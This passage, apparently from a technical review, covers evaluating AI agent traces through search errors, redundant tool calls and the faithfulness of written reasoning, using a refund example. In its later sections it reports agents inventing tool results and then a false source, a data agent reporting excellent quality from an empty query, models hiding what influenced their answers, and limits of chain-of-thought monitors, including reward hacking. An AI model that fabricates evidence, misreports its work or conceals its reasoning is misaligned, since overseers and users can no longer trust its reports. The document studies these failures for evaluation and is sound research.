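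One possible fix is to keep several search directions open for longer. HypoSearch, which Zhou and colleagues built for this, proposes up to five directions, searches each one separately and compares the evidence before it answers. It raised the accuracy of Qwen3.5-122B on a small BrowseComp subset from 46.7% to 60.0%. Running the ordinary agent five times and keeping its most confident answer reached 58.3%, so most of the gain may come from having several tries. However, HypoSearch used about 29% fewer tool calls than five full runs.

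Yu and colleagues show how much the pattern depends on both the agent and the benchmark. They had GPT-5 read the traces of two agents and label each run with its main error. The results below cover 100 tasks from BrowseComp and 100 from XBench-DS, a Chinese-language search benchmark.

| GPT-5's label | MiroThinker, BrowseComp | GPT-5-mini, BrowseComp | MiroThinker, XBench-DS | GPT-5-mini, XBench-DS |
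|---|---|---|---|---|
| No error | 17 | 14 | 72 | 19 |
| Ineffective queries | 47 | 41 | 4 | 3 |
| Relied on snippets | 17 | 20 | 3 | 0 |
| Stopped too early | 4 | 20 | 1 | 75 |
| Ignored retrieved evidence | 12 | 2 | 18 | 2 |
| Stuck on an irrelevant path | 9 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Poor queries were the largest problem for both GPT-5-mini and MiroThinker on BrowseComp, which fits the finding of Zhou and colleagues. On XBench-DS, GPT-5-mini mostly stopped too early, while MiroThinker more often ignored evidence it had already retrieved. A single table of common search errors would mislead the developers of at least one of these agents.

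The exact counts are less reliable. The first column adds up to 106 for 100 tasks, and GPT-5 saw the correct answer while judging the runs, which may have made it easier to conclude that a run had stopped too soon. GPT-5-mini answered 41% of the XBench-DS tasks correctly, but GPT-5 labeled only 19% of its runs "no error". GPT-5 therefore found errors in at least 22 runs that reached the right answer, though it may have been mistaken about them.

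### Hard cases

Whether a superseded page is unsuitable depends on the task. The 2024 policy would be the right source for a purchase made in 2024, but for order 4471 it is wrong retrieval, even though both versions allow 30 days. The search never returned the current policy, so the run also has a retrieval gap. The agent called the old page "the policy in force" without checking, which is closest to unverified source reliance. If the page had shown its date and the agent had applied it to this year's order anyway, Liang and colleagues' rule about attaching a fact to the wrong time would fit better. If the page had no date and the search returned nothing newer, the step would still count as wrong retrieval, but the shop should probably repair its search index before blaming the agent.

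**Conflicting sources.** Suppose the search returns two undated pages, one with a 30-day window and one with 14 days. Wrong retrieval occurs if the agent picks one page without trying to find out which applies. Finding both pages is not an error, nor is telling the customer that the policy is unclear. Yu and colleagues checked 200 long research reports for this problem, 100 from each of two agents, and found 33 that overlooked a contradiction or relied too heavily on one source. In 27 of those, GPT-5 also found claims that the retrieved evidence did not support. A reviewer who finds an ignored contradiction therefore has good reason to check the rest of the report.

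One BrowseComp question asked for the surname of a person mocked on social media as ugly. Kimi K2.6 found a snippet from a crossword-answer site that mentioned a "south sudanese economist", narrowed its search to South Sudanese economists and answered "Ajak". The correct surname was Chikwe. This is wrong retrieval because the agent narrowed its search based on an unreliable page it had not opened. A snippet can still be good evidence. If the shop's search had returned the full refund rule from its current policy, opening the page would have added little. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, GLM 5.1 had the best accuracy while opening a median of only two documents per question. The reviewer has to check whether the snippet contains the fact and comes from a source that can support it.

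**A right answer from memory.** An agent whose search fails may still answer correctly from what it learnt in training. If the task needs a source, this is still wrong retrieval, because the agent never obtained one. If the answer is common knowledge, such as the capital of France, the failed search doesn't weaken the evidence. The two gaps that Liu and colleagues define don't cover this case because they apply only to wrong answers, and Liang and colleagues studied only failed runs. SearchAtlas shows it as a link from prior knowledge to the answer. It may be rare on hard questions, since agents that missed the gold documents succeeded 2.2% of the time. It is probably more common with well-known facts, where the answer can also be out of date.

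### Judging documents that never came back

A reviewer with only the trace can work out precision, the share of returned documents that are relevant, if the trace includes their text. To work out recall, the reviewer also needs to know how many relevant documents exist. In the library example, the reviewer knows there should be four, because the library publishes one report a year. For order 4471, nothing in the trace suggests that a newer policy exists.

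A reviewer may know that something is missing but be unable to tell why from the trace. The search did not return the 2024 library report. The library may not have published it, in which case the agent should have said that the total was incomplete. The report may exist but not be in the index, or it may be in the index but the query was poor. It may also have ranked sixth in a search that returns five results. In each case the trace shows only that the report wasn't returned, but the fix is different.

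Liu and colleagues could separate poor searching from a poor search tool only because all six agents used the same tool and documents. The share of gold documents returned still ranged from 52.0% to 78.7%, so the difference had to come from how the agents searched. A reviewer with only one trace cannot make this comparison. On the open web, the model that judged whether an agent's facts were sufficient could detect that something was missing, but not how much.

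Liang and colleagues' annotators faced the same limit. They were not allowed to browse, and they could infer a coverage gap only when the trace showed that the agent had neglected an obvious line of search. Their labels therefore can't be used to test whether a reviewer would notice a missing document when the trace contains no sign of it.

To go further, a reviewer needs a copy of the index as it stood during the run, the lower-ranked results, or another way to find the documents. Repeating the agent's search may only return the 2024 page again. For order 4471, the reviewer would need the shop's list of current policies.

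## Unnecessary tool calls

A tool call is unnecessary if removing it would not make the result worse or less well supported. The agent that refunded order 4471 made five tool calls: two identical policy searches, an order lookup, a calculation of 80 × 1 and the refund. The second search and the calculation were unnecessary.

A needless call takes time to run, and its observation stays in the context, where the model reads it again at every later step. If the 2024 policy page is 1,000 tokens long, the second copy adds about 3,000 tokens to the refund run, because three model calls follow it. In *CARE-PO*, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to make 59% fewer tool calls, and the amount of text it processed fell by 67%.

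### The removal test

The test has two conditions because getting the correct result without a call doesn't show that the call was unnecessary. If the agent had inspected the goods and found them unopened, the inspection would have been necessary even though it didn't change the refund. Without it, the customer would still have received the correct €80, but the shop would have had no evidence that the refund was due.

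A reviewer should test calls one at a time, leaving out any already found unnecessary. If each were tested against the full run, both policy searches would look unnecessary, because either one supplies the policy. Removing both would leave the agent without a policy, so it makes sense to keep the first and count the second as unnecessary.

Removing a call here means deleting it from the trace and checking whether the remaining evidence still supports the result. Rerunning the agent without the call is a different test, because the agent might search for something else instead. A single rerun also can't separate the effect of the missing call from ordinary variation between runs.

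Three other faults are easy to confuse with an unnecessary call, but they need different repairs.

| Fault | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary call | The agent calculates 80 × 1 | Delete the call |
| Wrong call | The agent looks up order 4417 by mistake | Replace the call |
| Failed call | The refund tool times out | Retry, or use another tool |
| Missing call | The agent never inspects the goods | Add the call |

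Published definitions don't always separate unnecessary calls from poorly written ones. Chen, Dong and Dou (2026), in *ET-Agent*, distinguish redundant calls from calls that abort because of an empty query or broken code, and from insufficient calls, where the agent stops before it has what it needs. To find insufficient calls, they added a hint to failed runs telling the agent to reconsider, and about 20.8% of those runs then succeeded. But the instructions for their redundancy judge also cover "ineffective" calls, which return irrelevant or unhelpful results. Many of those are poor queries, which the agent should improve rather than drop.

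*ASTRA* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) goes further and gives a call with incorrect or invented arguments a zero, the same score as a repeated call. Its rubric would count the lookup of order 4417 as redundant, although the agent did need to look up an order. The score works as a general measure of call quality, but a developer who used it to measure waste would try to delete calls that need fixing.

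### Four ways to find unnecessary calls

The simplest method compares each call with earlier ones. Ye and colleagues use Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of words two texts share by the number of different words in both together:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The rule flags a call as a near-duplicate if it uses the same tool as an earlier call, its arguments are at least 0.8 similar, and its result is at least 0.9 similar to some earlier result. The two policy searches are identical, so the rule flags the second. If the agent had searched for "refund policy" and then "refund policy returns", the similarity would have been 2/3, and the second search would have passed even if it returned the same page. The calculation passes because it resembles no earlier call.

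This rule rarely flags a necessary call. Ye and colleagues had a model label 7,964 calls. The rule flagged 1,307 of them, and the model labeled 99.8% of those removable. But the model's labels imply about 2,500 removable calls in the untrained agent's runs alone, so the rule found at most about half.

The next method compares the run with a reference path. Long, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Making Every Tool Call Count*, study agents that answer questions about images with three tools: cropping, image search and text search. A teacher model turns the agent's own earlier attempts at a question into a list of necessary steps, each with a piece of evidence to look for, a suitable tool and the information to extract. A judge model then matches the agent's calls to these goals. If nⱼ calls aim at goal j, then:

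- repeated calls = Σ max(0, nⱼ − 1), summed over the goals
- off-path calls = the number of calls that match no goal

For order 4471, a reference path might contain the current policy, the order details, the condition of the goods and the refund. The agent tried to look up the policy twice, so one call is a repeat, and the calculation is not on the path. The comparison also shows that the agent never tried to check the condition of the goods. However, somebody has to supply the path, and many tasks have more than one.

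Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Final Answer*, consider it too expensive to write down every valid path. Their method, TRACE, works back from the answer instead. It stores each call with its arguments and result in an "evidence bank". After the agent has answered correctly, a model picks the smallest set of entries from which the answer follows:

efficiency = entries the answer needs / all entries

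In the refund run, the answer needs one copy of the policy page, the order details and the refund confirmation, so the efficiency is 3/5 = 0.6. TRACE measures only waste among the calls the agent made. An agent that made four useful calls when a better tool could have done the job in one would still score 1. The missing inspection doesn't lower the refund run's score either.

The evidence an agent used can also differ from the evidence it needed. The agent may have copied the €80 refund amount from the calculation 80 × 1. A program that credits the most recent source of each number, as SearchAtlas does in a tie, would keep that call. TRACE should drop it because the order lookup already contains the price.

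Kim and colleagues tested TRACE by planting unnecessary steps in correct runs. On runs from GTA, a benchmark for agents with tools, Claude Sonnet 4 labelled 94.6% of the steps correctly with the evidence bank and 86.1% without it. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B improved from 55.7% to 70.5% with the bank. On m&m's, a benchmark where the judge had to get the exact number of unnecessary steps right, the bank raised Llama's score from 44.6% to 64.1% but made almost no difference to Sonnet 4's. The original runs were efficient, so the planted steps probably stood out more than unnecessary steps would in a real search, where later queries often build on earlier ones that found nothing useful.

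Finally, a model can judge each call directly. Tian and colleagues give every call a 1 if it is necessary and a 0 if it is not, and take the average:

conciseness = (1/n) Σ TCᵢ

Here n is the number of calls and TCᵢ is the mark for call i. Their rubric gives no credit for calls that fetch information the agent already has, split up a job the tool could do in one batch, or come after the agent has reached its goal. The refund run would probably get 3/5 again. The judge used by Chen and colleagues is given the correct answer and outputs only whether the run contains any redundant or ineffective call, so the refund run would get the same "yes" as a run with 20 such calls.

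All four methods flag the second search, but they differ on the rest of the run.

| Method | 80 × 1 | Missing inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity between calls | Missed | Missed |
| Reference path | Flagged | Visible if the path includes it |
| Tracing what the answer used | Flagged, unless the calculation gets credit for the €80 | Missed |
| Model's judgement of each call | Flagged | Not part of the score |

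A developer could run the similarity check on every trace, since it takes little compute and its flags are usually correct, and use the other methods on only a sample.

### How common they are

Ye and colleagues collected 221 runs on GAIA by two Qwen3.5 models, with 9 and 27 billion parameters. A third model, Qwen3.8-27B, labeled each call as removable or not. It labeled 68.0% of all calls removable. These calls appeared in 183 runs (82.8%), which averaged 5.7 each. The larger model did only slightly better, with removable calls in 80.2% of its runs, compared with 85.7% for the smaller one.

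"Removable" is a looser test than the one above, because it includes calls the agent could have merged with a neighbouring call. If an agent looks up three orders separately when the tool accepts a list, it could merge the calls, but it couldn't delete one without losing information. The share of calls the agents could have dropped entirely is therefore probably below 68.0%.

Ye and colleagues sort the redundancy into three forms.

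| Form | What happens | Share of the 183 runs | Error rate of runs with this form |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new information | The agent searches aimlessly, rechecks a settled fact or splits one job into several calls | 90.7% | 42.2% |
| Repeated call | The agent makes nearly the same call and gets nearly the same result | 63.4% | 68.1% |
| Evidence gap | A useful lead appears, but the agent doesn't follow it | 41.5% | 73.7% |

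One run contained all three. The task needed yearly figures for individual countries, and a link to a World Bank table with those figures appeared in six of the agent's searches, but the agent never opened it. It reached its limit of 20 calls without answering, and only 5 of those calls advanced the task.

Evidence gaps are the rarest form but are associated with the most errors, probably because they resemble missing calls more than needless ones. An agent can still find what it needs after some useless searches, but the agent that never opened the World Bank table lacked the figures for its answer.

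This doesn't prove that the gaps caused the errors. By definition, an evidence gap leaves the chain of evidence incomplete, so the label partly describes a failed run. Hard questions may also produce both more ignored leads and more wrong answers. Repeated calls could cause a failure by using up the call limit before the agent answers, or they could start because the agent already has nothing new to try. A better test would point the agent to the ignored lead and check whether it then answers correctly.

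The forms also overlap so much that their error rates are hard to compare. Of the 116 runs with repeated calls, 79 ended in a wrong answer. At most 17 of the 116 had no calls of the "no new information" kind, so at least 62 of the 79 failed runs had both kinds. Since 70 failed runs had uninformative calls, at most 8 of them had no repeats. That is at most 12% of the 67 runs with uninformative calls but no repeats. Uninformative calls on their own therefore seem fairly harmless on GAIA, apart from their cost.

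### Excess calls in successful runs

Agents that get lost tend to search a lot, so failed runs can make redundancy look more common than it is in successful ones. Han, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *RideWay*, measured successful runs separately. Their agents book rides for simulated Chinese-speaking customers, with 26 tools for tasks such as finding addresses and matching drivers. For each of the 58 tasks, people first did the agent's job themselves, and the median number of tool calls they made became the reference:

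excess calls = max(0, the agent's calls − the reference)

Only 28.8% of 496 successful runs had no excess calls. In one run, a small model made 25 calls where people typically needed 7. It guessed at the location of a McDonald's in five searches before using the destination the customer had given. Han and colleagues chose the 496 runs to form pairs for people to compare, including pairs with different numbers of tool calls, so the share may differ among all successful runs.

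You can't tell which calls were unnecessary from the excess over the reference. For order 4471, a person might need four calls: the policy search, the order lookup, the inspection and the refund. The agent made five, two of them unnecessary, but its excess is only one because it skipped the inspection. An agent that made only the three useful calls would have no excess, even though it skipped the inspection too.

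Han and colleagues also asked people which of two successful runs was more efficient, and fitted a score to their choices. A successful run starts with a score of 1, which is multiplied by 0.88 for each excess tool call and by 0.78 for each excess message to the customer. Two excess tool calls lower the score about as much as one excess message, which makes sense because the customer has to read and answer the message.

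### Hard cases

A check that only confirms what the agent already believed can still be necessary if it could have come out differently. Rereading the 2024 page could not have shown that the policy was out of date, but checking the shop's list of current policies could have. The detection methods tend to undervalue such checks. TRACE keeps the smallest sufficient set of evidence, so it would drop a second source that agrees with the first. The rubric of Chen and colleagues treats a result as redundant if it is "unused in later reasoning", and an agent may not mention a check again if it went as expected. Tasks with higher stakes also need more checking. A shop might accept one source for a refund of €80 but want two for a refund of €80,000.

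Retries raise a different problem because the world may have changed since the first call. If the agent looks up an order before and after the customer sends back the goods, the requests are identical but the second returns new information. The near-duplicate rule of Ye and colleagues doesn't flag the second lookup because it compares results as well as arguments. Their training reward uses a simpler rule that ignores results, so it would give the second lookup an extra penalty. A status check that returns "not yet received" three times is harder to judge because the results also match, even though the agent had a reason to check again.

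The rubric of Tian and colleagues allows an agent to repeat a read when it needs the latest state. It also allows retries after a timeout or network fault, but not after a clear error such as "order not found". That distinction is sensible, but if a refund tool times out, the agent should check whether the payment went through before retrying, because a second request might pay the customer twice.

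Exploration can be useful even when it finds nothing. To answer the state bird question that Liu and colleagues describe, Kimi K2.6 checked the candidate states one by one. The searches for the rejected states don't appear in the answer, but they supported the claim that no other state fitted the clues. A reviewer who kept only the evidence for the mountain bluebird would wrongly call them unnecessary. A failed search for the 2024 library report in Millbrook is also useful if the agent then tells the user that the report seems to be unavailable, but not if the agent ignores the result and guesses the figure.

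Some calls are unnecessary only in hindsight. Suppose an inspection costs the shop €2, one returned item in ten has been opened, and refunding an opened item loses €80. Each inspection avoids an average loss of 0.1 × €80 = €8, so it is worth making, even though nine in ten change nothing. All four detection methods use the finished run, and some judges also see the correct answer, so they can estimate how many calls a perfectly informed agent would have skipped. To decide whether the agent made a mistake, a reviewer should judge the call by what the agent knew at the time.

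### Does penalising calls discourage checking?

Developers can train an agent with a reward that falls as the number of calls rises. Such an agent may learn to skip checks as well as repeated calls, since most checks don't change the result. Reviewers who mark runs down for extra calls could also push developers toward agents that skip checks.

The ride-booking study gives some support to this concern. In 22 pairs where the runs differed only in their number of tool calls, people preferred the shorter run 11 times and the longer run 11 times. Han and colleagues found that in all 11 of the preferred longer runs, the extra calls mainly verified something, such as whether a booking met the customer's wishes. People weren't simply guessing, since a second person agreed with the first on 78.3% of 23 such pairs. The efficiency score agreed with one person on only 52.2% of them and with the other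 on 60.9%. The sample is small, but it suggests that people notice whether a call was useful, which a count of calls doesn't measure.

Training experiments show that agents can learn to make too few tool calls. When Ye and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter agent with OTC-PO, an existing method that compares each run with the shortest correct run in its group, the agent averaged only 0.01 calls per run. Chen and colleagues multiply the reward for a correct answer by two scores, one that penalizes tool calls and one that penalizes long reasoning, and weaken both penalties as training proceeds. When they kept the penalties fixed, average correctness fell from 60.1 to 48.1 with no gain in efficiency. The loss was much larger on questions that need outside knowledge (51.5 to 33.9) than on mathematics (68.6 to 62.2), as one would expect if the agent had stopped searching, but the penalty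 on reasoning length may also have contributed.

Ye and colleagues also provide the best evidence on the other side. They trained models of three sizes, each with a low-effort and a high-effort setting. On GAIA, five of the six resulting agents made fewer calls and answered more questions correctly than the original models. The low-effort 27-billion-parameter agent went from 51.3% to 57.4% correct while its average calls fell from 10.66 to 5.20. For the 9-billion-parameter agent, over half of the reduction in calls came from runs that had previously used up all 20 calls, almost all of which had failed.

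Their reward also charges for evidence that the agent never obtained:

cost = (calls + exact repeats) / expected calls + share of required evidence missing

Suppose the shop expects four calls for order 4471 and requires three pieces of evidence: the current policy, the order details and the condition of the goods. The agent obtained only the order details.

| Run | Cost |
|---|---|
| The actual run, with five calls | (5 + 1)/4 + 2/3 ≈ 2.17 |
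| The same run without the two needless calls | 3/4 + 2/3 ≈ 1.42 |
| Four calls that obtain all three pieces of evidence | 4/4 + 0 = 1.00 |

The run with the inspection gets the lowest total penalty, even though it makes one more call than the run without it. In principle this removes the incentive to skip a required check. But an extra check that isn't on the list still only adds to the penalty. The list comes from a shortened version of an earlier successful run, so it may well leave out steps that only confirmed something. When Ye and colleagues removed the penalty for missing evidence but still gave failed runs partial credit for the evidence they found, accuracy hardly changed (39.6% instead of 39.8%), so the penalty for missing evidence may not be what protected accuracy.

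Even with this reward, the agents skipped some useful calls. The judge rated 21% of the calls skipped by the low-effort 9-billion-parameter agent as necessary. That agent's accuracy barely changed on GAIA, but it fell from 75.8% to 63.2% on 2Wiki, where most questions require combining two facts and there are few unnecessary calls to cut.

None of these experiments measured how well the evidence supported a correct answer. On one GAIA question about a clinical trial, the low-effort agent answered correctly with 3 calls and the high-effort agent with 7, and all four extra calls were checks. Accuracy can't show whether those checks were worth making. Across the whole benchmark, the high-effort setting was 4.0 points more accurate for the 9-billion-parameter model, 2.7 points less accurate for the 27-billion-parameter model and no different for the smallest. A penalty on the total number of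 calls therefore seems risky for an agent that handles money. The shop would do better to require the inspection and penalise only near-identical repeats, exempting status checks.

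## What the written reasoning can show

The tool calls for order 4471 don't show why the agent skipped the inspection, so a reviewer would naturally look at its written reasoning, often called its chain of thought. At step 4, the agent wrote that "the policy in force" allows 30 days, and it later refunded €80. A reviewer can ask three questions about the agent's statement about the policy.

| Property | Question | Order 4471 | How to find out |
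|---|---|---|---|
| Support | Do earlier observations back the claim? | Partly. The page gives 30 days, but nothing shows that it is in force | Read the trace |
| Consistency | Does the next action or answer follow from it? | Yes. The customer returned the goods after 28 days | Read the trace |
| Faithfulness | Does it report what actually led to the action? | Unknown | Change something and rerun the agent |

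A reviewer judges support and consistency by comparing one part of the trace with another. Faithfulness concerns what caused the refund. The same seven steps could appear in the trace whether the agent relied on the 30-day rule or refunded the money regardless of the rule because the customer sounded angry.

### Support

An agent can call a real tool and then report things the tool never returned. In Sentry's *Reading the agent traces is how you make the call* (2026), an engineer at the company, which sells monitoring software, describes building an assistant for a conference and asking it to name some famous speakers. The agent called `getTracks`, which returns the conference's themes but no speakers. It then answered that Sam Altman and Jensen Huang would be on the main stage, and named a founder of Stability AI who doesn't exist. When the engineer asked for its source, the agent claimed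 that `getTracks` lists the speakers for each session. Someone who saw only that a tool had run might have believed that claim.

*The Semantic Training Gap* (2026) describes a case that is harder to spot. A factory's data agent had to report quality problems at a bonding station. It made up an identifier for the station, so its query returned no rows. The agent took this to mean there had been no failures and reported that quality was excellent. In a later experiment with 72 tool calls, the model invented 43% of the identifiers.

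A program can catch some of these errors. Sentry's engineer suggests checking that every person in the answer appears in the tool's output or the speaker database. *AgentLTL* (2026), a system for checking traces against written rules, requires every entity in the final answer to appear in an earlier tool result. This rule would catch the invented speakers but probably not the factory error, because the claim that there were no failures contains no name to look up. To catch that error, the reviewer would have to apply the same rule to the query and check where the station's identifier came from.

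Names are only one of the things an agent can invent. *Agent-Diff* (2026), a benchmark of agents that use business software, distinguishes several kinds, which could look like this in the refund run:

| What the agent invents | Example |
|---|---|
| A value | Gives the customer a refund reference that no tool returned |
| A state | Writes that the warehouse has marked the goods as unopened |
| An action | Claims to have emailed the warehouse, but made no such call |
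| An outcome | Reports a successful refund after the tool returned an error |
| A capability | Assumes that the refund tool also checks the goods |
| Context | Cites a message the customer never sent |

A model can check claims that a simple rule can't. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) instructs a model to list supported and unsupported claims separately, using only the tool outputs as evidence. An honest report of an empty result counts as supported. The factory agent could therefore have written that its query returned no rows, but not that the station had no failures. Splitting a statement into claims also helps with step 4 of the refund run, where the tool outputs support the 30 days but not "in force".

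Unsupported assumptions are common even in successful runs. *StateMirror* (2026) examined 4,398 runs by coding agents and found that 43.9% contained at least one tool call based on an assumption that didn't match the agent's environment. The share was 46.6% for failed runs and 32.3% for successful ones.

The scaffold can also contribute to a wrong answer. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) studied fabricated tool use in the wrong runs of 13 models and found rates from 0% to 42.5%. In 462 of the 469 wrong runs in which a proprietary model was used and no tool ran, the model had written a tool request and a final answer in the same message. The scaffold accepted the answer and ended the run before the tool could start. A developer who read only the answer would blame the model and miss that the scaffold also needs fixing.

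A supported claim can still be false. If the 2024 page had been headed "current policy", the agent would have had support for calling it the policy in force, but the claim would still have been wrong.

### Consistency

An agent's next action can contradict what it has just written. In an example from *Gaming the Judge*, a web agent had to book a hot spring package from 30 March. It wrote that it needed to select 30 March, then clicked on 31 March. A reviewer can see the mismatch from the reasoning and the click alone.

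In *Reasoning Consistency Scanning*, Santano (2026) built a scanner that looks for such mismatches between a model's reasoning and its final answer. The scanner, a model with written instructions, checks for six kinds of inconsistency in the order below and assigns the first that fits. Recall is the share of examples of each kind that the scanner labelled correctly when running on Claude Opus 4.6.

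| Kind | What the scanner looks for | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Absent reasoning | The text doesn't engage with the question | 0.80 |
| Contradictory reasoning | The text argues for incompatible conclusions | 0 |
| Apparent confusion | The text is incoherent and reaches no conclusion | 0.50 |
| Reasoning reversal | The text reaches one conclusion and the answer gives another | 0.75 |
| Reasoning abandonment | The text raises a specific point that the answer ignores | 0.62 |
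| Perfunctory reasoning | The text is too thin to have produced the answer | 0.83 |

The scanner doesn't flag a model for considering several options before choosing one, or for giving a one-letter answer that follows from its reasoning. If the refund agent had written that the goods needed an inspection and then paid without one, the scanner should label this a reversal if the inspection was the agent's conclusion, or an abandonment if it was only a point along the way.

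Santano tested the scanner on 60 DeepSeek V4 Pro transcripts from one safety test. Some were unaltered, and others had an inconsistency planted in the reasoning or the answer. The recall figures are rough because each kind of inconsistency had only four to seven clear examples. Of the transcripts that Opus called consistent, 94% were, which suggests that many of its errors came from confusing one kind of inconsistency with another rather than missing inconsistencies.

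The results depended heavily on the model doing the scanning, even with the same instructions.

| Scanning model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.92 | 0.39 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.96 | 0.71 |

DeepSeek V4 Flash often failed to produce output in the required format, which may explain part of its low recall. Santano chose Opus because it did best on these 60 transcripts, so Opus would probably score somewhat lower on new ones.

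Santano then used Opus to scan transcripts by three models on other safety tests. Between 0% and 26% of the transcripts were inconsistent, depending on the model and the test. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rate, on multiple-choice questions about the stages of a model's development. Santano suggests that models treat reasoning as a formality when they only have to pick a letter.

However, Gemini's provider releases only a summary of the reasoning, and most of the flags in that group were for perfunctory reasoning. The summary may have left out detail that was in the full reasoning. One of the published examples of absent reasoning, from DeepSeek V4 Pro, has no reasoning text. Some of the measured inconsistency may therefore come from what the transcript recorded rather than from how the model reached its answer.

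Only one of the test cases was an agent task, so these rates are weak evidence about agents. The method has the advantage of working on existing transcripts, without rerunning anything. But it can't show that the reasoning was sound. For example, the refund agent's decision followed logically from a page that was out of date.

### Faithfulness

To find out whether a model reports what influenced its answer, researchers change the input and see whether the answer changes. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 models 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with each of six kinds of hint towards a wrong answer. One hint cited a Stanford professor, and another was presented as coming from a stolen answer key. If a model switched to the hinted answer, Young counted it as influenced and checked whether its reasoning acknowledged the hint.

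Earlier experiments of this kind found low rates. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) used a black square to mark the right answers in examples, then a possibly wrong option in the real question. Three reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, mentioned the square in 17% to 35% of the cases where it changed their answer. The best ordinary model mentioned it in 3%. Later in 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used six kinds of hint and reported rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

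Young's rates were much higher, but they depended on how they were measured. In one method, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning presented the answer as depending on the hint. The other method searched for telltale words first and sent only the remaining cases to three model judges.

| Influenced answers | Acknowledged, by Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, by words and three judges |
|---|---|---|
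| All 12 models | 69.7% | 82.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 94.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 98.9% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 81.0% | 71.9% |
| Professor hint, all models | 53.9% | 97.3% |

The gap for the professor hint probably arises because models sometimes mention the professor but give another reason for their answer. A word search counts these mentions as acknowledgements, while a stricter judge may not. Young's hints were also more explicit than those in the earlier study, so the rise from 39% to 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1 doesn't show that the model became more faithful.

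A reviewer who reads only the agent's messages to the customer would miss most acknowledgements. A keyword search found one in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the visible answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%.

Real influences may be less obvious than planted hints, which are easy to describe. In *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, Duzan and Cooper Stickland (2026) added irrelevant details to four kinds of task and tested seven models. They gave the models' reasoning to a monitor based on GPT-5 and told it exactly which detail to look for.

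| Task | Example of the added detail | Changes in which the monitor found the influence |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday choices | A passing remark about an airline's labour practices | 16% |
| Ratings | The essay's author is the grader's boss | 57% |
| Hard multiple-choice questions | The right answers in the examples share a position | 5% for six models, 75% for Grok 3 Mini |
| Choosing a code library | Concern about how a library treats its contributors | 93% |

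These rates are for favourable conditions, since a reviewer usually doesn't know what to look for. A developer can also lower them by accident. When models were instructed to focus on practical factors such as price, detection on the everyday choices fell from 16% to 5%, although the remarks changed the choices almost as often as before.

One possible explanation is that a simple influence needs no written reasoning. Duzan and Cooper Stickland tested this by splitting some of the remarks into long chains of facts, so that a model had to work out which airline was linked to the bad practices. Detection on everyday choices rose from 12% to 51%, but the monitor still missed about half of the changes.

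Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, show that an influence can stay hidden even when the model needs to reason to get the answer. They removed one detail at a time from medical cases and other prediction tasks, and ran each version at least 1,000 times where an effect looked likely. The comparison gives a minimum share of answers that depended on the detail:

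share ≥ (rate with the detail − rate without it) / rate with the detail

Suppose a shop runs the same refund case 1,000 times with the customer's remark "I've shopped here for ten years" and 1,000 times without it. The agent pays 900 times with the remark and 720 times without it:

(0.90 − 0.72) / 0.90 = 0.20

At least 180 of the 900 refunds depended on the remark, assuming that refunds that don't depend on it are no more common when it is present. But this doesn't show which refunds those were. Bürger and colleagues stress the same limit in their experiments, which measure a model's reasoning over many runs and can't determine the reasoning behind any single response. Since even thousands of reruns can't do that, reading one trace can't show whether a particular refund depended on the remark.

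One study examined thyroid diagnoses by Qwen3-8B in cases where the patient's sex had a noticeable effect and the model almost never got the answer without reasoning. It found that the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct diagnoses, but the written reasoning almost never used it. This influence need not be a mistake, since sex can be medically relevant, but a reviewer would not learn about it from the text. All four models in the study were fairly small, with at most 31 billion parameters.

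The reasoning can also misstate the model's motives. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) found that models' own values, such as a preference for the company that made them, shaped their answers to practical questions. On a task requiring rough numerical estimates, Claude models wrote in their reasoning that they were giving unbiased answers when they were not, while Qwen models explained how their values biased the result.

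Asking an agent to explain itself can't replace an experiment, because the explanation may be false. When the conference assistant was asked about its source, it made something up again. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted sentences into models' reasoning that changed their answers, and the models rarely disclosed the influence. DeepSeek-R1 disclosed it in 35.3% of cases when the inserted reasoning was plausible and 5.1% when it was extreme.

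A team worried about a particular influence on an agent's decisions can test for it directly. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) automates this by having a model suggest possible influences, changing them in the inputs and testing whether decisions shift. On three decision tasks with seven models, it found effects of gender and race that earlier researchers had identified by hand, as well as new ones such as fluency in Spanish. The models' written reasoning mentioned none of these effects.

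### Should reviewers read the reasoning or the actions first?

Reasoning text can give early evidence of an agent's intent. If an agent writes that it will skip the inspection to save time, a monitor can stop the payment. The tool calls would show nothing wrong until the money had gone. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues found in 2025 that monitors caught more reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) when they read the reasoning than when they saw only the actions.

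The reasoning doesn't have to be faithful to be useful in this way. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) distinguishes faithfulness from monitorability, which is how well a monitor can detect a given behaviour from the reasoning. An agent's plan to skip the inspection is worth knowing even if the reason it gives is wrong. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a person could follow the reasoning of several leading models and reach the same answer from it. The models scored well on hard benchmarks, but the test doesn't cover models that try to evade a monitor.

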